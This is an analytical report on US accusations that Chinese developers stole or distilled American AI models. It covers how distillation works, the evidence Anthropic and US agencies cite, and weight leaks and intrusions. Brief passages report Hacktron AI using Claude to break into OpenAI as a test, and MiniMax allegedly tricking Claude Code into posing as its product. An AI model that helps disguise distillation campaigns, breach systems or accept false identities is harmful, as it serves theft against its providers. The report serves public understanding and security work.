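# Allegations of AI model and research theft between the United States and China: the evidence, how it is checked and the proposed responses

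## What can be taken from an AI company?

American AI companies and US government agencies allege that Chinese developers have taken American AI technology. Some allegations concern files that an employee or intruder copied, or knowledge of how a company builds its models and the computers that train them. Many of the recent ones concern a practice that is harder to classify, in which a developer sends many questions to an American model and trains its own model on the answers. Chinese officials defend this as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Judging any of these allegations requires knowing roughly how a language model is made and which parts of it leave the company.

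### Building a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The calculation depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A model has anywhere from millions to more than a trillion weights, which are random before training.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, divide training into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining the developer feeds the model text from the web, books and code, often trillions of tokens of it. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that really comes next, and the training program shifts the weights slightly so that this probability rises. Formally, the developer looks for the weights Θ that make

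L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

as large as possible, where uᵢ is a token and the k tokens before it are its context. For a large commercial model this can take months. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. The developer first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces attempts, a person or a scoring program rates them, and training makes attempts like the highly rated ones more likely. Engineers call the whole sequence of datasets, objectives and settings a recipe, and companies seldom publish theirs in full.

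When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file. Anyone with that file and the necessary hardware and software can run the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how to protect such files, put the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models.

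### What a customer sees

Most of that access is through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send prompts to a model on the provider's machines and receive text back. The model's weights stay on those machines, and so, usually, do the numbers it computes while producing the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most leading models do not expose the raw scores used to calculate next-token probabilities.

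Many current models also write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers often hide or summarise this trace. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* includes a sample response of 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all of them but can read only the other 162. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw trace. The customer gets either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field. Both come with an encrypted copy of the trace, which the customer's program sends back to continue the conversation. In Anthropic's example, the summary for the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" is a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, ending in 21.

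The provider can record the customer's account, payment method and network address, as well as the time and wording of every request.

### Weights, know-how and behaviour

Someone who copies the weights file gets the finished model and can run it without restrictions or monitoring. They also avoid the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, they would then need only computing power to run the model, which it estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which they might infer from the structure of the weights. These prices are from 2024 and out of date, but running a model once is still far cheaper than training it.

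A copy of a model's weights does not include the training data or the method used to train it. Whoever takes the file can fine-tune the model, but building a successor from scratch takes the same resources any other developer would need. A transfer of several terabytes is comparatively easy for a company to monitor, and the company may be able to see from access logs who read the file. If the taker publishes the model or a modified version of it, the original developer can compare its weights with the original's. If the taker keeps the file private and only sells the model's answers, outsiders have much less evidence to examine.

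Research know-how is a looser category. It covers source code, chip designs, plans for the clusters of chips that train models, experimental results and training recipes. A rival who obtains a recipe learns which expensive experiments to skip. But RAND lists computing power, data and algorithmic improvements as the requirements for reproducing a model's weights, and a recipe supplies only the algorithmic part. (A chip design, similarly, is of little use without a factory that can make the chip.)

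Some ways of taking know-how leave more evidence than others. An employee who uploads a thousand internal documents to a private account leaves a record on the company's systems, but an engineer who changes jobs and remembers how things worked does not. Much of what such an engineer remembers is ordinary professional skill. RAND points out that a model's architecture is so little information that an engineer can memorize it, and that many more people must know it than need to read the full weights.

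Any customer can observe a model's behaviour, meaning which answer it gives to which prompt. A rival that collects enough of these answers can train its own model to respond in a similar way, a method called distillation. This requires no break-in or insider. The rival gains particular skills, such as writing code or working through mathematics, but it still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it.

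### Distillation step by step

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the theory of the method, credits Bucilua and colleagues with introducing it in 2006 as a way to compress a large model into a smaller one. With the question about the greatest common divisor, a single round goes like this:

1. The developer sends the teacher the prompt, which asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.
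2. The teacher returns an answer: 1071 divided by 462 leaves 147, 462 divided by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the result is 21.
3. The developer checks the answer and stores it with the prompt as one training pair. Repeated over many prompts, this yields a dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), with x for the prompt and y for the teacher's response.
4. The training program gives the student the prompt and the answer up to "462 divided by 147 leaves". Suppose the student assigns the correct next token, "21", a probability of 0.10. The error is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. The program works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts the weights a little, after which the probability might be 0.12 and the error about 2.1.

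The program does the same for every token of every pair, using the pretraining formula on the teacher's answers instead of web pages.

In distillation in the stricter sense, which dates to 2015 work by Hinton and colleagues, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. At the step above, it would learn that the teacher gave "21" a probability of, say, 0.97, and how the teacher spread the other 0.03. That requires access to the teacher's internals. Van Duijn and colleagues show that without this access, the target shrinks to the one token the teacher happened to produce, and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, therefore prefers to call today's practice synthetic data.

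A published case illustrates the scale. In November 2024, AsiaOne reports, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with about 72 billion weights. Qwen2.5-72B was already a capable model. Ten thousand examples can change how such a model answers, but are too few to teach a model language from scratch.

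The case also shows why distillation does not recover the teacher's weights. The student model starts with its own weights, often with a different architecture and number of weights, and training only adjusts them to produce text similar to the teacher's. Very different sets of weights can produce the same sentence. The result is a new file, and comparing it line by line with the teacher's would not reveal a copy.

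A student model can learn from a teacher's grades as well as from its text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, reports requests for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where the student learns from the teacher's judgement of the student's own attempts and may never see an answer the teacher wrote.

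How much a student gains is hard to predict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body, says the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer collects and how much computing power it has for training. A student may pick up the teacher's style while lagging on facts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small students that learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long chains of reasoning. Interconnects says data from a given teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers did not foresee. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a further obstacle because the student has to generate most of the attempts itself, on its owner's chips.

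A student model can become more capable than its teacher, because a developer can combine the teacher's answers with other data and further training. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats the teacher's ability as a ceiling on the student's, which is too strict for finished products.

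### When providers forbid it

As the Sonnet example suggests, AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models that cost less to run. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post that makes the accusations. Interconnects describes synthetic data as arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day. Outside developers may also distil a model if its licence permits it.

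AI providers object when competitors use their models' outputs to train rival models, and their terms can prohibit this even when the customer owns the outputs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer owns the outputs but may not use the service to train competing models or resell it without approval. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also assigns outputs to the customer and bars using them to develop competing models, with exceptions for classifiers that the customer does not distribute and for OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also prohibit developing models that compete with the service.

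The way a developer gets access to a model can be a second breach. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it says that developers there use proxy resellers, which resell access to the model and hide who the user is. Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the terms of the teacher model's provider or relies on disguised access. Accusers usually call it a distillation attack, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it adversarial distillation.

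Unauthorised distillation leaves evidence mainly in the provider's own logs, and a single request rarely reveals it. One sample prompt from Anthropic tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic treats it as a sign of distillation when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult.

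### Did it happen, who did it, and was it unlawful?

Every allegation of copying raises these three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

To prove distillation, an accuser must show both that someone collected a model's answers in bulk and that a particular model was trained on them. A provider can use its logs to show the collection. The training happens later, on machines the provider cannot inspect, so proving it takes a different kind of evidence. When weights or documents are taken, the complaint is about the copying itself, although what the taker did with the files afterwards may remain unknown.

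Attribution means naming the party responsible, with a stated degree of confidence. Anthropic says that it identified the three companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, details attached to the requests, the infrastructure behind them and, in some cases, matching observations by industry partners. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying logs, so readers cannot check the link themselves. The Shanghai project requires no investigation because the researchers published what they did.

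Whether something was taken unlawfully depends on the kind of taking, the contract and the country. Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime, and AsiaOne states that distillation as such is not illegal. US and Chinese officials discussed this issue in Chengdu in July 2026. According to Reuters, the Americans warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation and said it was open to acting in cases of such theft, but made no concrete commitments. The two governments can therefore agree that Chinese developers distil American models and still disagree about whether anyone has done wrong.

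The table sets out how the kinds of taking differ in practice.

| What someone takes | Access needed | Typical evidence | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Entry to the systems that store or run the model, by intrusion or through an insider | Access logs, large data transfers, a match between two sets of weights | Criminal charges or a trade-secret lawsuit; a published file is beyond recall |
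| Research know-how | A job at the company, a confidential business relationship or an intrusion | Downloads, uploads and messages; often nothing if the person only remembers | Trade-secret lawsuit or prosecution, court orders against use |
| Behaviour learned from outputs | An account, the taker's own or a reseller's | Patterns in prompts, payments and timing; similarities in the student's answers | Suspension of accounts, arbitration or a court order under the contract, government restrictions |

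## Have a leading company's model weights been stolen?

A search of news reports and official statements up to 5 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese actor stealing the weights of a leading American model. The nearest documented events are an intrusion into employees' discussions at OpenAI and two leaks of weights that companies had shared with outsiders. Some AI company employees reportedly believe that foreign states regularly steal weights, but public reports of this belief don't identify a specific incident.

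The US government's main public accusations against Chinese developers concern distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 on "industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory making the same accusation, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was about documents.

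On a web page, Aesop Academy (2026) goes further and says US officials claimed that weights were "being mirrored into private Chinese hosting environments". It gives no source, so the claim should not count as evidence until someone produces the official statement.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report that relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

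OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. The hack became public in July 2024.

The account of the intrusion comes from only two anonymous sources, but it is specific, and OpenAI's spokesperson did not deny the intrusion in the remarks the newspaper printed. The hacker's identity is much less certain, because the article reports only what the executives believed and does not explain why they believed it. OpenAI did not report the intrusion to law enforcement at the time, so no agency could use a company report to check who was responsible.

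### Two leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model, including the weights, to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through torrents, which let downloaders share pieces of a file with each other. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, an AI researcher, compared the leaked version with the one Meta had distributed and found that they matched. The files presumably came from an approved recipient, or from someone who got them from one.

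The second leak involved Mistral, a French company. In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. It did well enough in users' tests that people speculated about its origin, and one theory was that Mistral had quietly leaked it itself. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes a public statement by Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released it. The copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to make the file smaller, and it carried a watermark. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it was an old Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2. It still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

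Neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Both became public because somebody posted the files, and it then took days to establish whether they were genuine. The leaks provide little evidence of how a state would behave if it had the weights of a model that the developer had never shared.

### Attempts and access since 2024

The closest thing to a documented Chinese attempt on a leading company is a phishing campaign, in which attackers send messages that trick recipients into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, relays OpenAI's statement that a Chinese group called SweetSpecter has tried to get into the company this way since at least 2024. Mahmood does not report that the group succeeded or say what it was looking for.

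In September 2026, researchers at the firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI as a security test and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code is valuable research know-how, but it does not include a trained model. The test shows that a small firm with a commercial AI model could get past some of OpenAI's defences.

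Later that month OpenAI found a hidden recorder in one of its San Francisco offices. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) dates the discovery to around 30 September. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October and charged him with installing the device, and that OpenAI dismissed him. The charge is an allegation, and it concerns the recording of conversations rather than the theft of model weights.

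Anthropic described a different route in the securities filing for its November 2026 stock market listing. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it and probably will again. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they join. Companies can be liable for false statements in such filings, so the first claim is fairly strong evidence that fake applicants exist. The passage does not say which country they worked for or whether any got a job.

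### Warnings and insiders' beliefs

After the forum intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, but the company said his security concerns had not led to it. In an essay that year, which Mahmood quotes, he described an opportunity for theft, mostly of know-how. He wrote of "thousands of people with access to the most important secrets" and imagined a Chinese lab hiring one of them for $100 million.

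The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that the real risk lies in the models companies use internally before release. Like RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, it warns about what an attacker could do.

The most direct claim that states already have the weights comes from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which interviewed employees of American AI developers. In Mahmood's summary, insiders believe that nation-state adversaries regularly steal the weights of leading models, and researchers joke that their own company is "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. Mahmood, who works for an advocacy group that wants Congress to act against China, is relaying Gladstone's account of what unnamed employees said. The summary includes no date, company or model. Employees can know that security is weak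 without having seen a theft, and colleagues who repeat the same suspicion to each other are not independent witnesses. However, an employee who knew of a real case might be unable to give details.

Mahmood also argues from precedent that Chinese campaigns to steal secrets from AI companies are "no doubt underway". In 2021, a US jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, over a campaign to obtain aviation secrets such as engine designs. The case is a good reason to think China's intelligence services would try to steal from AI companies, but a much weaker reason to think they have succeeded.

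On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, gave the newspaper a similar assessment under her own name. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had said that no leading developer, itself included, could yet reliably stop such state attackers. The weakness is therefore well supported,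 since Anthropic conceded it despite having strong reason to deny it, but this evidence doesn't show whether anyone has exploited it.

The table ranks these claims by source. Court records rank highest because someone has to defend them before a judge, although a charge still needs proof. Named officials and companies risk their reputations when they make a statement, but they also choose what to reveal. Readers of a report based on anonymous sources have to rely on whoever interviewed them.

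| Claim | Grade of source | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer hid a recorder at OpenAI (2026) | Court record (a charge, unproven) and company statement | Not part of the reported charge |
| Chinese entities distil US models (2026) | Official government statements | No |
| A customer's employee leaked Mistral's Miqu (2024) | Company statement, by the chief executive | Yes |
| Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA (2023) | News reports, and a named researcher's comparison of the files | Yes |
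| A Chinese group sent phishing messages to OpenAI (since 2024) | Company statement, relayed by Mahmood | None reported |
| People applied to Anthropic under false identities | Company statement, in a securities filing | None reported |
| Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code (2026) | News report naming the firm | No |
| A hacker read OpenAI's internal forum (2023) | Anonymous report, two sources | No |
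| States regularly take leading models' weights | Anonymous report, second-hand | Alleged, with no incident given |
| A Chinese lab could buy a researcher's knowledge | Speculation by a named former employee | No |
| Chinese hosts hold copies of US weights | Unsourced | Alleged, with no evidence |

### Why a theft could stay hidden

Copying a weights file leaves the original in place and doesn't disrupt the company's service, so a theft may go unnoticed. Access logs may record the copying, but an intruder skilled enough to reach the weights may also be able to tamper with the logs.

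An insider has less to hide, because reading the weights may be part of the job. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy on insiders. Under ASL-3, one of its security standards, Anthropic commits to protecting against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders whom a state has compromised, although these people could copy the weights with the least effort.

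Someone who stole the weights would also not need to reveal them. They could run the model privately, for instance to find flaws in other people's software, or study it to improve their own models. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that a state would not make money by selling public access to the model. Russia, for example, lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. The argument is weaker for China, which has a large AI industry, although Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model, since customers could not get it elsewhere.

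A company that notices a theft may not disclose it. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the forum intrusion, although its executives might have decided differently if they had suspected a foreign government or lost a model. Disclosure can drive away customers and investors. Mahmood cites press reports that security staff at AI companies felt discouraged from telling policymakers about serious vulnerabilities, and that some companies had very restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Intelligence agencies may also stay silent, because announcing a theft can reveal to the other side how they discovered it.

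### How a theft might come to light

Even if a company misses the transfer of such a large file, it has a good chance of recognising its model once the thief publishes it or sells access to it. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer could then type the passphrase into a suspect service and check for that response.

Insiders can also reveal a theft. The press learned of the forum intrusion although OpenAI had told neither the public nor the police. But the company had announced it to its staff, so many people knew. A theft known only to a few security engineers and officials could stay secret for longer, and employees could not leak a theft that nobody had detected.

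How much the present silence is worth depends on the chance that a theft would have become public by now. Call that chance d, and let p be the probability someone gave to a theft before considering the silence. The probability afterwards is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p, the initial probability of a theft, is 20%. If 90% of thefts would have become public (d = 0.9), the lack of a confirmed case lowers that probability to about 2%. If only 25% would have (d = 0.25), it falls to about 16%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured d. It is probably high when the taker publishes the model, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu, and low when an intelligence service keeps it secret. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore decent evidence that no Chinese company is openly offering a copied American model, but weak evidence that no Chinese agency has one.

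Disclosure rules could raise d. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights should count as a "critical safety incident". If a law adopted that definition and required companies to report such incidents, a company's silence would be stronger evidence that it had not noticed a theft, though it could still have missed one.

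## What do US companies and agencies say Chinese developers did, and how did they trace it?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have said that outsiders tried to distil their models, and since April 2026 the US government has accused Chinese developers of doing so on an industrial scale. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges (a prompt and its answer). The largest campaign it alleged in February 2026 involved 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, and the largest it had alleged by September involved 151 million. The records behind these figures are private, so other people have to judge the allegations by what the accusers say about their methods.

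### The first accusations

OpenAI began warning privately about distillation shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a memo sent to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences.

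The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had observed activity by accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees. OpenAI also said that Chinese model developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors. Linking an account to an employee identifies the user and their employer but not their purpose, since an engineer at DeepSeek might use ChatGPT to fix code or to see how a rival performs.

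Mahmood told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and noted that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model. That description is weak support for the claim, because "external data" could include answers from American models or just mean ordinary web pages, some of which now contain text generated by ChatGPT.

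Google had disclosed a case in February 2026, the month of OpenAI's memo. Lawfare describes it in one sentence as an attack involving 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini model and doesn't say who sent them. That many answers would make a useful fine-tuning dataset, about nine times the size of the one the Shanghai researchers built from OpenAI's o1. Mahmood counts Google among the companies that have accused Chinese developers, but the 100,000 queries alone aren't evidence of Chinese involvement.

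### Anthropic names three companies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which is not much for a customer whose software calls Claude automatically, but the accounts stood out because they acted together.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic saw identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, and it traced the accounts to specific researchers through request metadata (technical details sent with a request, apart from its text). The prompts asked Claude for reasoning and grades, and some asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. The prompts about censorship fit a developer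 that has to release a chatbot in China, although a researcher studying censorship might send similar ones.

Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The exchanges came through hundreds of accounts of various types and focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps). Anthropic said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff but didn't specify which details.

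MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Anthropic says it found the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

### What each clue can prove

A full case against a developer has to show who sent the requests, who employed them, why they wanted the answers and whether anyone later trained a model on those answers. Each of Anthropic's clues bears on one or two of these points and has at least one innocent explanation.

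| Clue | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) addresses | The location or organisation from which requests came | Many people share one address, and a reseller's address hides its customers |
| Metadata that matches staff profiles | The identity and employer of a user | The employee was programming or testing a rival's product |
| Shared payment methods | One party paid for many accounts | A reseller, or a firm buying accounts for its staff |
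| Synchronised timing | One program controls many accounts | A reseller spreading its customers' work across accounts |
| Repetitive prompts about one skill | The purpose, collecting training material | A benchmark, or an app that sends the same instructions every time |
| Traffic that fits a product road map | A link to a particular future model | Companies compare themselves with rivals before a launch |
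| Partners' observations | The same actors used other providers' models | The partners relied on clues that Anthropic had shared with them |

Testing is the strongest of these alternative explanations for the DeepSeek campaign. A developer could produce 150,000 exchanges by asking Claude 10,000 test questions 15 times each, without training on the answers, but testing is a poor explanation for a campaign of 13 million exchanges. For DeepSeek, the content of the prompts matters more than the count, because a test would not need Claude to write censorship-safe answers or to grade other answers against a set of criteria.

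The partners' observations would be the best evidence if they were independent. OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek within two weeks of each other, each from its own logs, which makes it less likely that either misread its data. However, Anthropic also says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies. If a partner searches its logs for addresses that Anthropic has already labelled as DeepSeek's, a match shows that the same accounts or machines appeared in both places, but it doesn't confirm that Anthropic labelled them correctly.

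### From an account to a trained model

The MiniMax case shows how the clues fit together, and how little of the reasoning an outsider can check.

1. **Many accounts belong to one operation.** Anthropic infers this from metadata and from the infrastructure the accounts used. Only Anthropic has these records.
2. **The operation collects training material.** The requests concentrated on coding and tool use, and their volume and structure differed from normal use. Outsiders cannot read the prompts.
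3. **MiniMax runs the operation.** Anthropic relies on metadata and infrastructure again, and says the timing fitted MiniMax's public road map. Anyone can look up the road map, but Anthropic did not publish the dates of the traffic, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.
4. **MiniMax trained a model on the answers.** This happened, if it did, on MiniMax's machines. The quick move to Anthropic's new model is some evidence, because a developer collecting examples wants the best teacher available. Ordinary customers also switch to better models.
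5. **The finished model learned something from Claude.** Outsiders can investigate this step by testing the model's answers, once MiniMax has released it.

Anthropic's "high confidence" applies to step 3, the attribution of each campaign to a company. A reader who accepts that attribution may still be less sure about the training. Doubts at separate steps also add up, even when each step looks solid. If, to use invented numbers, the first three steps each have a probability of 95% and the fourth 80%, in each case assuming that the earlier steps hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.95³ × 0.80, or about 69%. Just Security notes that it is also difficult to measure from the outside how much the student gained.

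### The White House, the State Department and Alibaba

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation official in a memo blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he promised to share intelligence on the campaigns, including their tactics, with American companies. He also predicted that models built this way would be unreliable. Security Management asked the White House for more details about the threat and got no reply.

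The State Department then sent a cable to its diplomats. TechRadar reports that it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked diplomats to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation" with foreign governments. Anthropic had accused the same three companies two months earlier. The department may have had its own intelligence or may have been repeating Anthropic's claim, so the cable adds little unless the department says what it relied on. Both documents appeared shortly before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in May.

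Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. (Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* says "more than 25,000".) Those exchanges average about 640,000 a day over the 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account, so a provider that examined one account at a time might notice nothing.

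The letter attributed the campaign to operators "affiliated with Alibaba and Alibaba Qwen". That wording covers employees acting on instructions, but also a contractor or a team whose managers did not ask where its data came from.

Kratsios made a more specific accusation in the summer, that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's most capable public model. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates the accusation to July, while CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* dates it to June.

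### The advisory of 8 September

The most detailed government accusation is a joint advisory (AA26-251A) on what its title calls "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". In it, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, and list the American models whose outputs each company allegedly used to train its own.

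| Company | Alleged period | Alleged teachers | What the company allegedly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | R1 and V3, in legal tasks, agents and several kinds of writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o) and K3 (from Fable 5), software engineering, mathematics |
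| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and the programming tool Claude Code | M2, in reasoning and software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Step 4, in coding and agents |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens collected |

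Besides alleging distillation, the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. They also say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They argue that DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that the company got through distillation.

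The agencies describe methods in detail but do not publish the evidence that ties a method to a company. They give no account numbers, traffic dates or matched profiles of the kind Anthropic described in February. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it may know things that no AI company could learn from its logs. In their claims about individual companies, the agencies do not say which claims rest on such intelligence and which came from the AI companies.

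The lists also contain errors or at least loose wording. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but then the period is wrong. Moonshot's list has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which is Google's nickname for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under an open licence, so Moonshot could have distilled it without disguising anything. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make individual entries unreliable without other support.

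The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation forms the "core" of these companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Counting requests can measure how much a company collected, but not what share of its model's ability came from those requests.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence assessments, "likely" conventionally means a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. If the agencies used the word that way, they see a roughly 20 to 45% chance that the government did not know.

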